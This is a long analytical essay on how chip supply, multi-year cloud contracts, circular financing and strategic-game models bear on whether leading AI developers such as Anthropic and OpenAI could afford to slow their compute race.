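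Suppliers can discourage buyers from padding their orders by demanding prepayment or using take-or-pay contracts, in which the buyer pays for what it reserved even if it doesn't use it. Nvidia has instead given some of its largest customers with good credit longer to pay for big orders spread over several quarters, and its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. Those terms are generous for a seller whose customers are already waiting for supply, and they make ordering early cheaper for companies that are already rich.

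TSMC is more suspicious because it has to pay for factories that will outlast any one order. It says it checks customers' forecasts against cloud providers' spending, finances, construction and power supply, and it has sent a team to the United States to check progress on data centres and power plants. After these checks, it still found that demand exceeded supply. Oracle reported 97.9% usage of its AI chips, and customers were paying more for CoreWeave's old ones, which is hard to explain if the shortage is only a result of inflated orders. The shortage is probably real, but nobody outside these companies can say how large it is.

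### What the suppliers stand to gain

The race has been very profitable for Nvidia. In the three months to late October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Its net income of $65.3 billion was larger than its revenue in the same quarter of 2025. Its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November after a disclosure about his personal behaviour. His interim successor, Colette Kress, promised investors that the company's ambition wouldn't change.

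A chip maker does best when it has many buyers who fear falling behind one another. Each buyer then orders more chips than it needs to serve its customers, and those extra orders would disappear if the buyers agreed to slow down together. Nvidia would also suffer if one buyer won the race, because that buyer could bargain harder or switch to its own chips. So Nvidia has reason to want a long, close race. In November 2025 Huang listed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as customers and added, "We run them all", according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

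Nvidia also pays to keep its customers in the race. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers, and it guarantees some customers' data-centre leases. It expected about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year to come from AI developers that it supports financially. Kress told investors that these companies were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support, and that Nvidia's risk was limited because the chips could go to other customers. That is plausible while chips are scarce, but if several developers failed at once, there might be no other customers to take them.

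One reason for this generosity is that Nvidia depends on a few large buyers. Three direct customers provided 44% of its revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, going by the shares in EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Nvidia didn't name them, and a direct customer can be a firm that assembles servers for others, so the figure doesn't show who ends up using the chips. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* argues that some big buyers may cut back, which gives Nvidia a strong motive to invest in neoclouds and AI firms that could replace them.

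Nvidia's customer base is less diversified than it appears from its revenue breakdown. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for 56% of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, and neoclouds, industrial firms, governments and other buyers accounted for the rest. But the big cloud companies also rent computing capacity from neoclouds, so some of the neoclouds' demand comes from them.

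Those same customers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Google has the TPU and Amazon has Trainium, and in August an analyst asked Huang about chips that OpenAI and Anthropic were developing, including OpenAI's Jalapeño. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models in one company's cloud, while Nvidia's can do every kind of AI work anywhere. Amazon has its own chip to promote but still ordered 2 million from Nvidia, which suggests he has a point for now. Customers' own chips may weaken Nvidia's hold on the race, but they don't relieve the shortage of factories, because TSMC makes them too.

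Nvidia has another reason to want the race to continue, because it needs customers for the products that will use the parts it has ordered. With gross margins around 72%, production costs are about 28 cents of every dollar of sales, so $390 billion of supplies would go into roughly $1.4 trillion worth of products. Its commitments to suppliers and customers together came to $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

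A company in Nvidia's position is unlikely to favour slowing down, and its public statements suggest that it doesn't. At a Paris technology conference in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about the dangers of AI, and argued that the safe way to develop it was in the open. In August 2026 he told investors that "everybody has to build infrastructure". TSMC has a similar interest. When Asian chip shares fell in October 2026, partly because of talk of slowing AI development, TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say the company has become more open about the bargaining power its lead gives it.

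Nvidia would also like to sell more to China. In November 2025 Huang estimated that market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of an investor call, and Nvidia was talking to the US and Chinese governments about it (Alpha Spread). That year it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a US bill that would have made chip makers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. By mid-2026, sales to China under US licences were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the company assumed none in its forecasts.

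Nvidia's immediate loss is less than $50 billion, because during a shortage it can sell much of the same capacity to other customers. The loss could be larger in the long run if Chinese developers get used to Chinese chips and don't return to Nvidia.

### Whether longer lead times will slow the race

In October 2025 Epoch AI argued that the supply chain would soon slow the growth of compute by itself. In its account, investors don't know how much a huge data centre will earn, so they would rather fund one round of expansion and see what it brings in before deciding on the next. Epoch AI estimated that the wait between rounds grows by about a year with each tenfold increase in scale. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A very large data centre takes two or three years, and investments of around $300 billion could require new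 chip factories, which take four or five.

Its example is OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars after

log(1,000/15) / log(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years,

or around 2030. Epoch AI's estimate with longer lead times is around 2035. The difference may look too big, since growing from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two tenfold increases and should add less than two years. But the delays accumulate. Growing 2.2 times is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each round takes about a third of a year longer than the round before, and every later round has to wait for the earlier ones. A simple calculation on these lines comes out close to both of Epoch AI's dates.

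| Compute stock | Years needed if every round takes one year | Years needed if each round takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1 | 1.0 |
| $73 billion | 2 | 2.3 |
| $160 billion | 3 | 4.0 |
| $351 billion | 4 | 6.1 |
| $773 billion | 5 | 8.4 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 9.3 |

The result depends heavily on the length of the delay, which Epoch AI states inconsistently. Its best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but in its closing caveat it treats eight months as the normal case and four as a plausible lower figure. By the same calculation, reaching a trillion dollars would take 8.0 years with an eight-month delay and 6.7 years with a four-month delay.

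A year later, the evidence supported Epoch AI on lead times but not yet on the slowdown. Huang's figure of two to three years for a data centre site matches Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC's extra factory in Tainan should take under two years from announcement to production, much less than four or five years, though TSMC was presumably planning it before the announcement. OpenAI's spending on compute was on course to triple in 2026, faster than the trend Epoch AI started from, which was growth of 2.2 times a year.

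OpenAI's plans for 2030 also look closer to the old trend. Nvidia said in August that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030. At Huang's price of $60 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $720 billion. The calculation above gives about $770 billion by mid-2030 without longer lead times and about $230 billion with them. The comparison is rough because Huang's price includes more than chips and OpenAI may never build everything it has planned.

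Still, long lead times slow growth only if investors wait for one round's results before they start the next. In 2026, developers, cloud providers and Nvidia ordered for 2028 before they knew how 2027 would turn out. If companies start a larger project every year, and each takes three years, a larger project still finishes every year. But if AI revenue disappoints, they will have several rounds of spending to regret instead of one, a risk that Epoch AI expected them to avoid.

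Epoch AI may yet be right about the industry as a whole. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, and the company expects growth to slow to about 75% the next year because supply can't keep up with demand. Some of that growth will come from higher prices, so the number of chips will grow more slowly than revenue. OpenAI can outpace the industry by taking a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

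### Where the chain could slow the race

The supply chain keeps the race going, because shortages push developers to order early and suppliers profit when they do. It is also the easiest place to slow the race. If one developer stops, its rivals can take its chips, but a limit on chip production would hold back every developer that uses those chips. Only a few companies would have to carry it out: ASML for the most advanced lithography, TSMC for most fabrication, and three firms for memory. Limiting electricity would work poorly, because its suppliers are scattered across many countries and developers can move to wherever power is available.

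A limit on chip supply takes effect sooner the closer it falls to the finished chip. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has, and growth in output would fade over about two years. If TSMC made fewer AI chips, developers would feel the shortage within months. Halting shipments of finished chips would work immediately, but the halt would have to cover every chip designer, or buyers would switch from Nvidia to AMD or Google.

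None of these limits would affect the chips already in data centres, which developers could keep using to train and run models. About 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and many more have been sold since. A production cap would also favour whoever had the most chips when it began, so developers that expected a cap would rush to order more beforehand.

The companies that control the bottlenecks have little reason to limit supply themselves, and Nvidia and TSMC are spending heavily to remove the shortages. To slow compute growth in 2027, a government would have to target chips or the factories that make them, because a cut in orders for lithography machines would already have been too late by December 2026 to make much difference.

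## How cloud contracts and borrowing make slowing down costly

A developer can slow down without permission from a chip maker or a government. But by late 2026, the leading developers had promised to pay for compute many years ahead, and they would owe much of that money even if they didn't use the compute.

### From contract to obligation

A developer signs a contract to rent computing capacity for several years. The cloud provider borrows against the promised rent to build the data centre. When the data centre opens, the developer starts paying rent, and the provider uses it to repay its lenders. The developer then has to earn enough to cover the rent, which so far has meant releasing better models and finding more customers.

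Developers have to sign cloud contracts long before they know what they will earn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the problem in December 2025. If the company reserves too little computing capacity, its customers may go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans for slow growth, near the 10th percentile, so it expects faster growth about nine times in ten.

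A developer can keep the freedom to slow down by renting compute for short periods, but it will pay more than rivals that commit for years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than the same compute under a multi-year contract. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives this as a main reason why an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567 million. The other main reason was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme, without which Anthropic would still have made a profit.

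Anthropic disclosed its main contracts in October and November 2026, while preparing to go public. The table's figures for the first three contracts come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The amount of the SpaceX contract comes from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and its exit terms come from Parekh (2026), *'The Gang's All Here' in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia*.

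| Supplier | Amount | Period | What Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 – July 2033 | if it spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 – April 2036 | same rule; it can leave only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 – June 2033 | any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, or everything if Microsoft breaks the contract |
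| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | May 2026 – 2029 | everything, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and SpaceX are about the same size, but only the Google contract would be a serious obstacle to slowing down. Anthropic would owe Google the full minimum even if it switched off every chip. It can leave the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, which would cost about $9 billion at the roughly $3 billion a month it pays from December 2026. SpaceX, which builds competing models, can leave on the same notice, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), so it could take its chips back within three months.

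Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for compute, according to its amended prospectus of November 10. That is much more than the $517 billion figure that circulated in September, which The Information got by adding up deals announced over eleven months, as Parekh explains. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the year from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

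OpenAI's $750 billion is a forecast of its compute spending through 2030, so it isn't directly comparable. 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, trace it to a Wall Street Journal report of July 22. The previous forecast was about $600 billion. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, says the increase was meant to give OpenAI's models an edge while compute was scarce. A July presentation to investors put the total at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The two July figures may count different costs.

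OpenAI's signed contracts come to less than the $750 billion it forecasts. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, put its disclosed contracts at $614 billion by 2030, according to 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The largest are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and they typically run for five to eight years. OpenAI owes the money only as capacity comes into use, so late or abandoned data centres would reduce the bill. Its contract with CoreWeave has a ceiling of $22.4 billion but no guaranteed minimum. About $136 billion of the forecast has no disclosed contract behind it, and OpenAI could presumably drop that part cheaply.

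Anthropic can pay its bills for now. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, and it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. But the bills get bigger. From October 2027 to the end of 2030 they average

(451.6 − 70.7) / 3.25 ≈ $117 billion a year.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute. To keep its compute commitments to that share, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its revenue at the time. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

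Anthropic's customers have made few such promises. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It has been offering discounts to customers who make multi-year commitments, but for now it owes suppliers far more than customers have committed to pay it, so it can't safely stop growing.

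### How the debt reaches the suppliers

Cloud providers spend heavily because of these contracts. Oracle had $638 billion of contracted future revenue in mid-2026. It reported free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion and planned to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares, according to 鲍 and 张. CoreWeave's free cash flow was minus $5.7 billion in a single quarter. It funds its expansion mainly with debt, new shares and customer prepayments.

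Some lenders rely on rent from a single developer. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than expected, Broadcom was to cover part of the loss for lenders holding the safest classes of the debt.

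A developer's decision to slow down also affects companies that don't build models. A pension fund that holds a cloud provider's bonds has a financial interest in the developer's revenue continuing to grow, even if the fund has no view on AI safety.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, or guarantees its debts, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Late in 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). The servers ran on Nvidia chips, so part of Nvidia's investment could go from Anthropic to Microsoft and back to Nvidia as sales. The two investments could cover at most half of the $30 billion, so Anthropic had to find the rest elsewhere.

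As of its July 2026 quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments for new data centres, according to a count by The Information cited by Parekh. These include promises to buy capacity and agreements to pay landlords if tenants default. Nvidia had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in neoclouds. Its total shareholdings, which included stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, were worth nearly $100 billion.

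Lenders usually won't finance the full cost of a neocloud's chips. Nvidia's investment helps cover the rest, and its guarantee to pay the rent if the tenant can't makes the building easier to finance. The neocloud then buys chips from Nvidia.

Colette Kress of Nvidia has also argued that the commitments wouldn't all fall due at once, even if major customers defaulted. If Nvidia kept making profits at the rate it did in the quarter to October, it could cover the whole $164.5 billion in about seven and a half months. But if many neoclouds failed together, Nvidia's profits would probably be falling too.

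Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is even more direct. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of quarterly rent on chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. The interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt each quarter. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would become

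1 × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 ≈ $1.56 billion.

Paying the rent later helps a company that expects to be much larger in five years, but a company that expected to slow down would do better to pay it now.

Google's financing gives Anthropic an even clearer reason to grow, because Google can make $30 billion of it depend on revenue targets. The targets are redacted in the published contracts. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and missed a target, it could lose funding from one of its largest backers when its revenue was already short.

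Suppliers can legitimately finance their customers, as car makers do when they lend people the money to buy cars. The soundness of the arrangement depends on whether someone outside the circle of suppliers and developers eventually pays, and Anthropic's $17.0 billion of quarterly revenue suggests that many people do. The financing still keeps companies in the race that ordinary lenders would have turned away, and it gives them more compute than they could otherwise afford.

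### Why cloud providers own part of their competitors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, although its models compete with their own. These investments make sense because the three companies earn more from renting out computers than from models.

A cloud provider can't be sure that its own models will win, but if it owns part of a competitor, it gains something either way. It gains much more if the competitor also rents the provider's data centres. Sean calculates that Amazon's contract with Anthropic makes up about 19% of the future revenue that Amazon's cloud business has under contract. A large developer is also a good first customer for chips such as Trainium and the TPU, which Amazon and Google would like others to buy instead of Nvidia's.

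Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. It had invested $8.0 billion in the company by 2025 and has since offered it a credit facility, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The credit becomes available in stages as Amazon completes data centres and delivers compute to Anthropic.

These investors have little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. They have more influence through the compute they supply. Anthropic warns that its suppliers might put their own needs first, or learn enough from its use of their machines to compete better against it. Partly for this reason, it has begun leasing chips for data centres that outside partners will run for it, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years.

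Google's stake in Anthropic should slightly reduce competition between the two companies, since Google loses less when a customer switches from Gemini to Claude. But it does nothing to restrain spending on compute, because if both companies slowed down together, Google would earn less from renting compute to Anthropic and less from Gemini, and its stake would be worth less.

### What six months of slowing down would cost

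Suppose a developer stops training new models for six months but continues to serve its customers. Some of its chips then have nothing to do, and someone still has to pay for them. If *G* is the idle capacity in gigawatts, *P* the cost of building a gigawatt, *L* its useful life in years and *t* the length of the pause in years, the wasted value is

*G* × *P* × *t* / *L*

Parekh puts *P* at $50 billion or more. Five years is a reasonable guess for *L*, since that is how long the leases for Anthropic's new data centres run. Leaving one gigawatt idle for six months would then waste $50 billion × 0.5 / 5, or $5 billion.

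The next table assumes that half of a developer's capacity goes idle.

| Developer's total capacity | Idle half | Cost of six months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at the end of 2025: 1.9 GW | 0.95 GW | $4.8bn |
| Anthropic's deals from October 2025 to September 2026: at least 14.8 GW | 7.4 GW | $37bn |
| OpenAI's plan for 2030: 30 GW | 15 GW | $75bn |

These figures are rough. If the equipment lasts eight years, a six-month pause costs $3.1 billion per gigawatt instead of $5 billion. Buildings last longer than chips, which also lowers the cost, while interest raises it. At Broadcom's 9% rate, six months of interest on $50 billion adds more than $2 billion. Under any of these assumptions, the cost rises with a developer's capacity, so the same pause will cost far more in 2030 than it would have at the end of 2025.

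However, a developer can use idle training chips to serve customers, who would have been easy to find in 2026, or rent the chips out if its contracts allow this. Older chips were getting more expensive to rent, and Jim Cramer said CoreWeave's chief executive expected to earn more from four-year-old Nvidia chips in 2027 than in any year since buying them (Thoelcke). If a developer recovered 80% of the value this way, the cost of an idle gigawatt would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. SpaceX did better than that by renting chips to Anthropic, which helped its AI business make its first profit.

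A developer that pauses alone and rents out its chips is likely to rent them to a competitor, whose models then improve faster while the developer's own improve more slowly. If all the large developers paused training together, so many chips would reach the rental market at once that the price would fall, and each developer would recover less money than if it had paused alone.

Lost growth would probably cost more than idle chips. To go from its third-quarter rate to $200 billion a year by the middle of 2029, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow steadily by about 49% a year. On that path, a six-month setback would leave revenue about 18% lower, a shortfall of about $36 billion a year by then, when most of its compute bills will still be coming in. The loss depends on competitors, because customers are less likely to leave if nobody else has a better model.

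The contracts therefore make slowing down expensive, but a rich developer could still afford it for a while. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Even with no revenue, that would cover the first year's compute commitments. OpenAI could less easily afford to slow down, because it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in through 2030 and will need investors to supply the difference (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*).

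### The strains of autumn 2026

Investors became more nervous in October, especially about neoclouds, because these companies borrow heavily and have little other business to fall back on. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% in a week. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds, the annual return investors demand for holding them, rose above 15%. Two neoclouds that Nvidia backs, Firmus and Lambda, withdrew or postponed their plans to list on the stock market.

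In June, Nvidia had agreed to support Firmus's purchase of about $15 billion of servers, and after the listing failed, Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more. Parekh compares Nvidia to a central bank for the companies that buy its chips, but unlike a central bank, Nvidia profits when those companies borrow to buy more.

The large cloud companies had trouble too. Amazon's shares fell about 7% at the end of October after it reported negative free cash flow. Google lost about half a trillion dollars of market value the same week because of investors' concerns about its spending. Investors rewarded Microsoft, which had been more restrained in its spending.

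Investors then became more optimistic again. CoreWeave reported strong results in November and its shares rose 30.8% in a week, although they were still down 23.4% for the year. A prediction in October that the boom was over would have looked wrong a month later.

On November 26 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned about the whole system, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

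The Bank of England also counted just over $4 trillion of total exposure at six companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this figure adds existing debt to promises that don't appear as debt in the accounts, such as leases, guarantees and orders, and is not a forecast of losses. Because so many companies have promised to pay one another, a failure at one can leave several others short of money.

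### Whether a squeeze would end the race or speed it up

Lenders could stop the build-up of compute before any government or group of developers agrees to, and lenders don't need to coordinate or verify what anyone is doing. If enough of them refuse to lend, neoclouds (specialist cloud providers) can't build, data centres open late or not at all, and developers are limited to the chips they have. Moerdler thinks neoclouds will be under the most pressure when compute stops being scarce, because they rely on expensive borrowing and a steady flow of tenants.

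But a squeeze of this kind would hit the weakest companies first. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have plenty of money and could rent or buy what bankrupt neoclouds left behind, probably at a discount. The race would then have fewer participants, with cheaper compute. A crash also would not remove the chips already in data centres or stop researchers from finding better methods. It would slow the growth of compute, perhaps by a lot, but its timing would not depend on whether safety work was ready.

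Milder financial pressure could make safety worse. A developer with large fixed bills and nervous investors needs revenue soon, and it can get some by releasing a model before testing is complete. Google's revenue targets would add to the pressure. The contracts give developers a reason to cut testing to pay for compute, though this doesn't prove that any has done so. Financial pressure can also slow research, because a developer that is short of money may move chips from experiments to paying customers.

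A shortage of money would probably make developers hurry at first, then slow them down if it got worse. A developer that can still get out of trouble by selling more has a strong reason to hurry, but one that can't pay for its next data centre however much it sells has to slow down. OpenAI would probably feel a shortage sooner than Anthropic because it has to raise far more outside money.

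## When rivals would choose to slow down: the race as a game

How much a developer loses by slowing down depends on whether its rivals slow down too. Economists study such decisions as games, in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Two simple games look almost the same, but in only one of them does holding back always leave a player worse off. People often assume that the AI race is that game.

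### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, and pacing means holding them to a rate that safety work can match. Each cell gives the value of the result, first for A and then for B. In a prisoner's dilemma, the numbers might be these:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
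| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

The other game is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
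| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing ahead of a slower rival is now worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it risks disaster, and the other payoffs are unchanged. A now does best by doing whatever B does. Two outcomes are stable, one where both developers pace and one where both race, because neither gains by changing course alone. If A thinks B will pace with probability *q*, pacing is worth 3*q* to A and racing 2*q* + (1 − *q*). A should therefore pace if *q* is above one half.

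In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down needs penalties, because each side would break it even if it were certain the other would keep it. In an assurance game, the agreement holds without penalties once each side believes the other will keep it, so both need good reason to believe that. Promises alone achieve little in either game. In both tables, A is better off if B paces, whatever A does itself, so even a developer that secretly planned to race would promise to pace.

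### How two firms can end up pacing

The tables simply assume their numbers. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, derive the results from profits and risk instead.

In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than safety does. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters happen, so a hazard of 0.1 a year means roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year.

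Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A*₁ and a rival at *A*₂ earns profit at the rate

e^(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂)

Here *α* measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* measures how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when both advance. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose both firms start level with safety. If they pace together, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) without risk. If they race, their profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but they face a hazard *λ*. Per unit of current profit, the two futures are worth

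pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

If the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, *λ* stands for the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The outcome depends on how *λ* compares with two cutoffs, which the middle column gives for *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
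|---|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | below 0.5 | only racing |
| between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | both racing and pacing |
| above (1 − *g*)*α* | above 1.0 | only pacing |

A firm that paces gives up 1 − *g* of its speed, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival also paces, the firm regains (1 − *g*)*β*, because the rival draws customers away more slowly. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and it is worthwhile if the hazard is above that cutoff. A firm that paces alone loses the full (1 − *g*)*α*, so its cutoff is higher. Even then, it reduces the risk only while it is ahead, since the risk depends on the most capable model.

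With *r* = 3 and a constant hazard above the safety level, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 1/2.4, or about 0.417, so both firms prefer to race. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345, so both would prefer to pace.

But at 0.9 they may still end up racing. If both are pacing and one speeds up, its rival sees this and speeds up too, so the first firm gets 0.345 instead of the 0.4 it would have got by continuing to pace. Now suppose each expects the other to race whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead then gets 0.340 if it paces until its rival catches up and then races again, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing throughout. So each firm should do what it expects its rival to do, even though the technology, the profits and the danger are the same in both cases.

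Firms in this model don't face a prisoner's dilemma, because rivals respond at once and neither firm can get ahead while the other stays slow. The temptation to try returns in an extension where firms learn of each other's progress late. Threats based on past behaviour don't change the condition much. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, but only if each firm does at least as well when both pace as when both race.

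The numbers are illustrative, and the unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, the cutoffs are disaster risks of about 5% and 10% a year. In the first example, the hazard is then 4% a year, and both firms choose to race even though this soon gives the world about a one in three chance of disaster within ten years. Racing is in their interests because firms in the model count only their own lost profits, not everyone else's losses.

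Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because firms that pace themselves to it give up less. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 is enough to rule out permanent racing.

More surprisingly, stronger rivalry also helps. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1.0. When profits depend heavily on a firm's position relative to its rival, both firms lose little by slowing down together. Developers should therefore find it easier to agree to limit training and experiments, which mostly help them outdo each other, than to limit how much they serve customers. Each still has to believe that the others will slow down, because racing remains stable too.

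Waiting too long can make restraint impossible. If both firms are already above the safety level, they have to stop completely until safety catches up, with no growth and with the danger still present. At a hazard of 0.9, a pause of length *T* followed by pacing is worth

(1 − e^(−3.9*T*)) / 3.9 + 0.4 e^(−3.9*T*)

This falls below the 0.345 from racing once *T* exceeds about 0.12, or 15 months if one unit of time is ten years. Two firms that would have chosen to pace from the start will race if they are further ahead of safety than that.

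### Models that reach other conclusions

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger won't slow the race. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. It is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. With probability *π* it is safe, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each country *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

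deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The difference between them is *πV* − *I*. The disaster has dropped out, because a country suffers it whether it comes first or second.

If *π* = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 200, deploying first beats coming second as soon as AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it is worth doing for its own sake only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where countries deploy although they expect to lose by it. If *D* doubles, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring any country from deploying.

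The algebra is right, but it leaves out the option of neither country deploying. If AGI is worth 40, deploying first yields −18 and coming second yields −40, while both countries would presumably get zero if neither deployed. Adding this option turns the suicide region into an assurance game, in which each country would rather wait if it trusted the other to wait. Tan deliberately excludes the option by treating the rival's acceleration as given once a race is under way.

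The result depends more on that assumption than on the disaster being shared. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also share the disaster, but they can make it less likely by slowing down. In Tan's model, waiting only changes who deploys. Tan's model may describe the last weeks of a race against a rival that won't stop, but it poorly describes the years before, when both sides can still adjust their speed.

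The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the prize would remove the reason to deploy too early. Google and Amazon already have a weak version of this guarantee through their stakes in Anthropic. Tan's other remedy is a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

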